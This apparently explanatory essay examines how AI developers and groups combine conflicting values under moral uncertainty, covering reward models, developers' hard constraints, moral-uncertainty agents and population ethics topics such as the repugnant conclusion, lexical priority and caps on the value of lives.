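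Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy carries a similar risk. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and developers can judge the answer by the score at the bottom 1% of that range. The team tested this on data that mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness. For *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging by the bottom 1% reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution is useful when low scores signal real danger. But if the reward model captured every rater's values, a little over 1% of raters could make any answer score badly by objecting strongly enough.

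### Absolute rules in developers' documents

Developers can also write absolute rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of hard constraints, including a ban on helping people build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Claude should not weigh these constraints against anything else. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain "root"-level rules that neither users nor developers who build on its models can override.

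These rules have lexical priority whatever the users think. If the people who write them ban the forbidden ingredient at this level, the chatbot should never recommend it, even if only three users in a billion object. If they leave the ban out, it has to compete with other considerations, even if most users think it absolute. Whether the ban has priority therefore depends on the share of these writers who support it. Halpern and colleagues note that such a constitution is itself made by combining people's principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

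Anthropic's constraints limit what Claude does rather than giving it goals to pursue, so Claude can obey all of them at once by refusing. They therefore meet Rawls's condition that the first demand can be fully satisfied. They apply only when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be breaking one. Because this is a probability threshold, small risks that each fall below it could still add up to a violation across many conversations.

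### Agents that weigh moral theories

Earlier researchers tried to build agents that take a vote among moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman trained simulated agents on trolley problems, where saving the people on a track may require harming someone else. The agents moved around a small grid, and the number of people on the track varied from one to ten. In *Nash voting*, each theory learned how to spend a limited budget of votes. *Variance voting* gave the theories' values the same spread. The researchers mapped the agents' behaviour across 300 divisions of credence between the theories and 300 values for the number of people at risk. These experiments were far simpler than training a chatbot on real people's judgements, because each training run took less than a day on one processor and the researchers specified the moral theories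 themselves.

Szabo and colleagues later proved results about fanaticism in such agents. More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argued in *Accounting for Context* that an agent should consider the situation when it combines moral theories. For example, consequentialist theories assume that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, but often it can't. They showed that taking context into account can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the agent to prefer one act to another if every theory does.

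Suppose, for example, that an agent is equally likely to face a predictable or an unpredictable situation, and must choose between two policies, x and y, before it knows which. It will give consequentialism 90% credence in the predictable situation and 10% in the unpredictable one, and will give the remaining credence in each case to a rule-based theory.

| Situation | Advantage of x for consequentialism | Advantage of x for the rule-based theory | Weighted by credence |
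|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −1 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

Both theories prefer x on average, but the agent chooses y because each theory has the most weight where it prefers y. Szabo and Modgil consider this a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found within each one. They blame aggregation methods that ignore context. Harsanyi's argument for adding up values depends on a Pareto principle, so if they are right, the argument doesn't apply to such an agent.

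### Whether people's judgements can replace moral theory

Developers often rely on people's judgements because there is no agreed moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this only moves the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule should combine them.

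The main example is an automated moderator that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removal has one consideration in its favour, a norm about protecting children, and one against, the suppression of a historical document. Leaving the photograph up has two in its favour, preserving the document and keeping public-domain material available, and one against, possible harm to the dignity of the person pictured. If an option is permissible when at least two considerations favour it, the moderator may only leave the photograph up. If a single consideration against an option vetoes it, neither option is permissible.

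Asking more people which option they prefer wouldn't show which test to use. Some might vote to keep the photograph because more considerations favour it, and others might cast the same vote because they give historical truth absolute priority.

Baum and Slavkovik are right that a moral choice remains, but it can still be worthwhile to move that choice to the question of who should vote and how. People who will never agree about the photograph may agree on that question, though they are less likely to once they can see whom each method favours. With 40 absolutists in the medicine example, ordinary RLHF ranks the substitute first and Nash learning selects the cheap medicine, so a developer who knows how the group divides can choose the outcome by choosing the training method.

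## Population ethics and values that grow with the number of lives

In a group of fixed size, adding up the members' values leads to the same choice as averaging them. The two methods can lead to different choices when a decision changes how many people there will be, as decisions about family policy or the risk of human extinction do. *Population ethics* is the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In one of its main theories, value grows without limit as the number of lives increases, and several of the alternatives include absolute requirements.

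### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the *total view*, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, while on the *average view* it is the one with the highest average. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare 4 people whose wellbeing averages 50 with 16 people whose wellbeing averages 25. The smaller population is better on the average view, but the larger one is better on the total view because its wellbeing adds up to 400 instead of 200.

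In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the *repugnant conclusion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his definition: for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger one would be better, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living". Suppose a life with a wellbeing of 0 is no better or worse than no life at all. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion, and 20 trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 2 trillion. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, stresses how bleak the second world is. Its people aren't in pain, but each has only a tiny amount of joy in a lifetime.

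The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has other implications that seem at least as bad. Suppose 100 people have a wellbeing of 50 each. Adding one person who suffers so much that her wellbeing is −10 lowers the average to 49.4, while adding ten people with good lives at 30 lowers it to 48.2. The average view therefore favours adding the person who suffers. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that, according to formal proofs, any theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion must give up some other principle. Zuber and colleagues (2021) argue that a theory can be acceptable without avoiding it.

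### A small belief in the total view

On *person-affecting* views, creating happy people does not make the world better. On one version, the only people who count are those who will exist whatever we decide. Suppose the 100 people in the medicine example do not object to the ingredient, but the cheap medicine lowers fertility. If they choose the substitute, each loses 3 units, and N more people are born over the following centuries, each with a life worth 100 units.

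The cheap medicine is better by 300 units on the person-affecting view, and the substitute is better by 100N − 300 units on the total view. Someone with 5% credence in the total view and 95% in the person-affecting view therefore expects the substitute to be better by 5N − 300 units.

| Extra lives N | Advantage of the substitute on the total view | Expected advantage at 5% credence | Credence in the total view above which the substitute wins |
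|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | −250 | 30% |
| 60 | 5,700 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99,700 | 4,700 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 99,999,700 | 4,999,700 | 0.0003% |

The threshold is 3/N, where N is the number of lives. Absolutists with a penalty of M determine the outcome under a plain sum when their share exceeds 3/M, so the number of lives has the same effect here as the size of the penalty.

Under majority rule, the outcome depends on whether the 5% is a minority of members or a small credence that every member holds. If five members are certain of the total view and 95 reject it, the substitute loses by 95 to 5 for any N. But if every member has 5% credence in the total view and votes for the option with the higher expected value, the substitute wins by 100 to 0 once N is above 60.

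Greaves and Ord argue that real populations may be large enough for this to happen. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. They also suppose that giving up 0.1% of everyone's lifetime wellbeing today would reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The expected gain is 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so about 1% credence in the total view is enough to support the sacrifice.

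The estimated ratio for settling other planets is 100 million. This assumes 100,000 settlements that last 200,000 years, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and that present people lose 10% of their wellbeing for a century. If there are only ten settlements and they last 1,000 years, the ratio falls to about 50, and 2% credence is enough.

These figures are based on the assumption that helping someone who already exists has the same value under both views. If we instead rescale the views to give them equal influence, Greaves and Ord think the result in realistic cases is an open question.

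The average view is also outweighed in large populations, because one more person hardly changes the average. Suppose n people have an average wellbeing of 50, and we could add someone at 10. On the total view, this is a gain of 10, and on the average view, it is a loss of 40/(n + 1). With 5% credence in the total view and 95% in the average view, adding the person has higher expected value once n is at least 76. If the average view's units were worth a million times as much, the threshold would be about 76 million people, which is still below the world's population.

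*Critical-level* views can outweigh the total view even when the population is large. On these views, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. Suppose someone has 5% credence in the total view and 5% in a view with a critical level of 30. Across these two views, each extra life at wellbeing 10 has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or −0.5, so their combined expected value falls as more such lives are added. Whether adding lives raises or lowers expected value therefore depends on how good those lives are.

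Greaves and Ord accept that such results sometimes count against maximising expected value. For example, a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't decide what anyone does. They think their realistic cases are more like insuring a house against an unlikely fire, because nobody who knows the arguments should have a credence much below 1% in the total view. This defends the extinction example well, since a credence of about 1% is enough there. It doesn't help with the repugnant conclusion, because in a large enough population even a one-in-a-billion credence leads to something very close to it. Greaves and Ord concede that this might justify changing the rule for extreme cases.

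### Cowen's impossibility argument

Cowen argues that the repugnant conclusion is one case of a general problem with weighing different values. He shows that no theory can meet four conditions:

- It can rank any two outcomes.
- Total wellbeing counts for something.
- No value can win merely by being present in a large enough amount, however badly the outcome does on all the others.
- No value ever stops mattering, so a large enough addition to it always makes a real difference.

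The proof compares a world rich in culture and dignity with one that has little of either:

1. Keep adding wellbeing to the poorer world and leave everything else as it is.
2. By the third condition, the poorer world's overall score has to stay below some ceiling. Otherwise, enough wellbeing would make it the better world.
3. A score that keeps rising but never passes a ceiling must level off, so later additions raise it by less and less.
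4. Even huge additions of wellbeing therefore end up making almost no difference, which the fourth condition rules out.

Cowen shows that the problem doesn't depend on creating people. Suppose a windfall could either give 20 million people fantastically happy lives or make everyone's chair very slightly more comfortable. If there are enough people, the more comfortable chairs produce more total wellbeing.

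McLaughlin's *The train to crazy town* applies the argument to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its supporters want the number of people helped to matter, but most don't want it to override rights, family ties and everything else. McLaughlin concludes that no systematic theory can satisfy both wishes, and that dividing one's confidence among several moral theories doesn't help.

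Commenters on the post disagreed, and one pointed out that an absolute ban on killing would also have enormous weight. McLaughlin accepted that the proof does not apply to an infinite penalty, but doubted that any plausible ban would cover all the troubling cases. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the wellbeing in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected wellbeing by 2%, but after ten presses the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. A ban that forbade pressing the button would have to forbid almost any risk to human life.

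Another commenter objected that the total view doesn't dominate under variance voting, bargaining or following one's favourite theory. McLaughlin replied that such methods avoid this only if they can't rank every possible set of options. Variance voting, for example, doesn't seem to work for a set with no limit on how good the options can be. The commenter's point was that it can rank any finite list, as long as we accept that adding an option may change the order of the others. This is a good answer in practice, because real groups choose from finite lists. But it means that groups can avoid Cowen's result only by letting their ranking of options depend on what else is on the list.

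McLaughlin's own solution is to give up the first condition and accept that some outcomes can't be ranked. That may suit a person thinking about what she values, but a group that can't rank two policies still has to follow one of them, and will probably keep the one it already has.

### Goods that outweigh any number of lesser lives

Cowen's third condition also excludes lexical priority, since the higher value would always take precedence. Some philosophers consider lexical priority the best way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Parfit suggested in 1986 that losing the best things in life might make the world worse even if total wellbeing greatly increased. In 2016, he defended a view on which the existence of enough people with a high quality of life is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives are much less good.

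A lexical pair can represent such a view. The first entry stands for the best things in life, such as great art and deep friendship, and the second for ordinary pleasures. If ten billion people each have (1, 50), their total is (10 billion, 500 billion). If everyone in another world has (0, 0.1), the first entry of that world's total is 0 however many people live there, so that world is always worse.

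This theory still adds up everyone's wellbeing. Jacob Nebel has argued on these grounds that the total view leads to the repugnant conclusion only if a single ordinary number can measure each person's wellbeing.

Lexical theories also avoid a well-known series of impossibility theorems. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, each of which seems hard to deny. One such condition, *non-elitism*, implies that it isn't worse to make one well-off person slightly worse off if this brings enough other people up to her new level. The proofs assume that we can get from any level of wellbeing to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have both pointed out that this assumption is Archimedean, and lexical theories reject it. Repeatedly halving someone's share of the best things in life never brings it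 to zero. Some step has to take a life from having a little of them to having none, and on a lexical theory that step is never slight.

### Extreme suffering

Other theories give lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering. One of Cowen's examples shows their appeal. Prometheus is chained to a rock and will be tortured for 200 million years. We can free him or make everybody's chair slightly less uncomfortable. On the total view, we should improve the chairs if there are enough people. Someone who thinks that no number of uncomfortable chairs could be as bad as this torture gives extreme suffering lexical weight, at least against mild discomfort. The strictest *suffering-focused* views go further and hold that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness.

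Suppose a group of 100 is deciding whether to found a settlement where 10 billion people will live over the centuries. The average life there will be worth 100 units, but one life in a million will contain extreme suffering. The members vote on what is best overall. Ninety-nine of them hold the total view, so each values the settlement at a trillion units. The other member holds a strict suffering-focused view and values it at (−10,000, 1 trillion). If the group adds up the pairs, the settlement gets (−10,000, 100 trillion) and loses to (0, 0). One member therefore prevents 10 billion lives, although she would lose a majority vote 99 to 1.

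Making the settlement safer or larger wouldn't help, because the expected number of terrible lives would still be above zero. If she instead gave each terrible life a finite penalty, it would have to exceed 10 billion units, the value of 100 million good lives, for her to win. The settlement's size doesn't affect that figure, because the numbers of good and terrible lives grow in proportion.

A second lexical voter could reverse the result. Suppose one of the 99 gives priority to excellent lives instead, counts each as +1, and expects 1% of the settlers to have one. The first entries then sum to 100 million − 10,000, so the group founds the settlement. This result depends on giving one excellent life the same weight as one terrible life. If the group gave a terrible life more than 10,000 times the weight of an excellent one, it would again reject the settlement.

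Critics object that a strict suffering-focused view makes painless human extinction the best outcome, since any long future will contain some extreme suffering. Supporters of the view can reply that they must also respect other people's lives and wishes, so they may not bring extinction about. But this duty protects the rest of the group only if it affects the values these supporters submit. If they report only how good each outcome is, a rule that adds up lexical pairs will choose extinction whenever it is an option.

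### Moving from one case to another in small steps

The usual objection to lexical theories uses a sequence of populations. The first has ten billion people at wellbeing 100, and each later population has twice as many people as the one before, with everyone's wellbeing 1% lower. Each step nearly doubles total wellbeing and makes each life only slightly worse, so each new population seems better than the last. After 459 steps, everyone's wellbeing is below 1. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final population is better than the first.

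The population doesn't have to double at each step, since we can add as many people as we like. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, a lexical theory must therefore include some step at which no number of people with slightly worse lives would be better than the previous population. A similar sequence leads from one person's torture to slightly milder pain for many more people, and eventually to a huge number of people sitting in uncomfortable chairs.

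Defenders of lexical theories have several replies:

- The critical step isn't really slight, because it removes the last of the best things in life. But two lives may differ only in one minute of great music. It is hard to believe that a single life with that minute is better than any number of lives without it.
- There is no sharp boundary. Parfit thought that comparisons between such different lives are often imprecise, so that for many pairs of populations neither is better. This makes the theory more believable, but leaves a group without a ranking for a wide range of choices.
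- "Better than" isn't transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored this possibility at length. A group that accepted it could face a cycle even if all its members agreed about everything.

The alternative, accepting every step, is also unattractive, because it requires accepting the repugnant conclusion and leaving Prometheus on his rock.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a sequence of trades, much like Wilkinson's thousand, that uses probability instead of wellbeing. Each trade multiplies a dying person's remaining years of happy life by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any of those years is less than 1 in 10²¹.

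Probability has no natural break between high and low, though wellbeing might have a hidden one somewhere between excellent and mediocre lives. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three faults. A *reckless* theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough reward above any sure thing. A *timid* theory sometimes ranks a slightly lower probability of a greater reward as worse, however large that reward is. The remaining theories deny transitivity.

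### Who votes when a decision changes who will exist

Future people can't vote, so a majority vote follows the wishes of people alive today. In the fertility example, if all 100 members vote for the cheap medicine because it is better for them, it wins 100 to 0, even if a million people would otherwise have been born.

Including the people whom the decision affects doesn't give a clear answer, because most of the people who ever exist would support whichever choice was made. If N is 1,000, choosing the cheap medicine results in 100 people, all of whom benefit from that choice. Choosing the substitute results in 1,100 people, 1,000 of whom exist only because of it.

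There may also be no choice that a majority supports afterward. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 members want to have children and 40 want the group to stay small, and that the 30 children who would be born will grow up to agree with the 40. If the group has the children, 70 of the 130 members will regret it. If it doesn't, 60 of the 100 will regret that.

When a group adds up or averages values instead, deciding whose values count amounts to choosing a theory of population ethics.

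| Whose wellbeing the group counts | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| People who already exist, added up | Presentism, a person-affecting view |
| People who will exist under every option, added up | Necessitarianism, another person-affecting view |
| Everyone who would exist under each option, added up | Total view |
| Everyone who would exist under each option, averaged | Average view |

If a group gives future people representatives and adds up everyone's wellbeing, it acts on the total view even if none of its living members accept that view. Someone who wants to prevent this has to consider how the group defines its membership as well as how it combines values.

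Digital minds would make the electorate much easier to change. In 2021, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that minds running on computers could reproduce very quickly by copying themselves, which would challenge the principle of one person, one vote. If the three absolutists in the original medicine example were digital minds, five doublings would produce 96 voters and a sixth would produce 192, enough to outvote the other 97.

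The group could make copies share their original's vote, so that copying adds no voting power. Each of the 64 copies of one absolutist would then have 1/64 of a vote. That seems fair on the first day, but less so after the copies have led separate lives for 30 years. Limiting copying would avoid this problem, but a believer in the total view would object that the limit prevents lives worth living.

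Shulman and Bostrom also discussed digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Such a mind would have one vote under majority rule, like anyone else, but a few of them could have a claim to nearly all resources if decisions were made by simply adding up wellbeing.

### What it costs to limit the value of lives

A cap on the value of future lives would stop the total view from dominating the decision. Suppose the group in the fertility example counts at most 5,000 units for future people. At 5% credence, future people add at most 250 units to the expected value of the substitute, which is less than the 300 units the present members lose by using it. The cheap medicine then has the higher expected value for any N. But 50 lives are enough to reach the cap, so the group treats the 51st person and everyone after her as worth nothing.

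A smoother cap would give every life some value, but that value would still have to depend on how many other lives there are. If each extra life is worth the same amount, v, however many other people there are, then n extra lives are worth n × v. Suppose the group maximises expected value on a common scale, and the other theories have at most S units at stake. A credence of p in the total view then decides the outcome once n exceeds S/(p × v), however small p is, provided it is above zero. To prevent this, the total value of n lives has to stay below some ceiling, so later lives must add less than earlier ones.

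Beckstead and Thomas use a three-way choice to show how strange the results can be. Their argument is general, but a specific cap makes it easier to follow. Suppose x million lives are worth 100x/(x + 1) units, so that a million lives are worth 50 and no number of lives reaches 100. A group can do nothing or start one of two projects, and which lives exist depends on chance.

| Option | 10% chance | 0.02% chance | 89.98% chance | Expected value with the cap |
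|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 billion lives | None | None | 9.990 |
| Small project | 1 billion lives | 1 billion lives | None | 10.010 |
| Large project | 1 trillion + 1 billion lives | None | None | 10.000 |

With the cap, the small project is best. Even if the large project created a trillion trillion lives, its expected value could never exceed 10.

Suppose that the billion lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy, and that nothing the group does can affect them. The group is then choosing between a 0.02% chance of creating a billion lives and a 10% chance of creating a trillion. It still rejects the large project, which offers 1,000 times as many lives with 500 times the probability. If the galaxy were certain to be empty, the large project would be worth 10.00 and the small one 0.02. The group's decision therefore depends on people it can't affect.

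The same problem can arise on Earth. Cowen points out that if extra lives count for less in a large population, the lives of a large group could turn out to add almost no value because a census had missed many other people. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was much worse than the records suggest. If the records are right, the world's value is already close to the cap, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if the records are right.

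Rescaling has a similar effect. Under range normalisation, if the total view's best option would create a trillion equally good lives, each life is worth a trillionth of the range. Removing that option could make each life worth a thousand times as much.

Supporters of the total view have a strong reply to all such limits: they ignore real people. If an absolutist raises her penalty from a thousand to a million, nobody else is worse off, but if the number of future lives rises from a thousand to a million, there are 999,000 more people, each with as much to gain from life as the first. A rule based only on the size of a number treats both increases the same way.

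A group could limit how much any one person's gain or loss counts, then add up the results without a limit. In the original example, a limit of 50 units per person would stop the three absolutists from defeating the cheap medicine. But each future person could still count for up to 50 units, so the total view's influence would still grow without limit as lives are added. At 5% credence, the substitute would become the better choice with 120 extra lives instead of 60.

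Lexical priority allows each life to keep the same value however many others there are. If value is a pair of entries compared in order, and ordinary wellbeing is the second, no amount of wellbeing can outweigh the first entry. But then even the smallest credence in the theory that supplies the first entry is enough to decide the outcome, so a different demand now dominates.

Refusing any limit also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward. They imagine a civilisation that could build a wonderful utopia but instead uses nearly all its resources to look for a way to produce infinite value. Its researchers become increasingly confident that there isn't one, but they are never certain, so they never stop looking.

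Someone who rejects recklessness may still be unable to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to a person who is unsure which theory is right, maximises expected utility, and prefers an option whenever every theory she considers ranks it higher. Her values must be a weighted sum of the theories' values. If one theory sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, however little she believes in that theory.

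*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a 2024 reply to the paradox, recommends deciding without formal decision theory when it leads to bad results, as people did for most of history. One person can do this case by case, but group members who accept the total view will disagree with the others about which results are bad, so the group needs another rule for when to set the theory aside.
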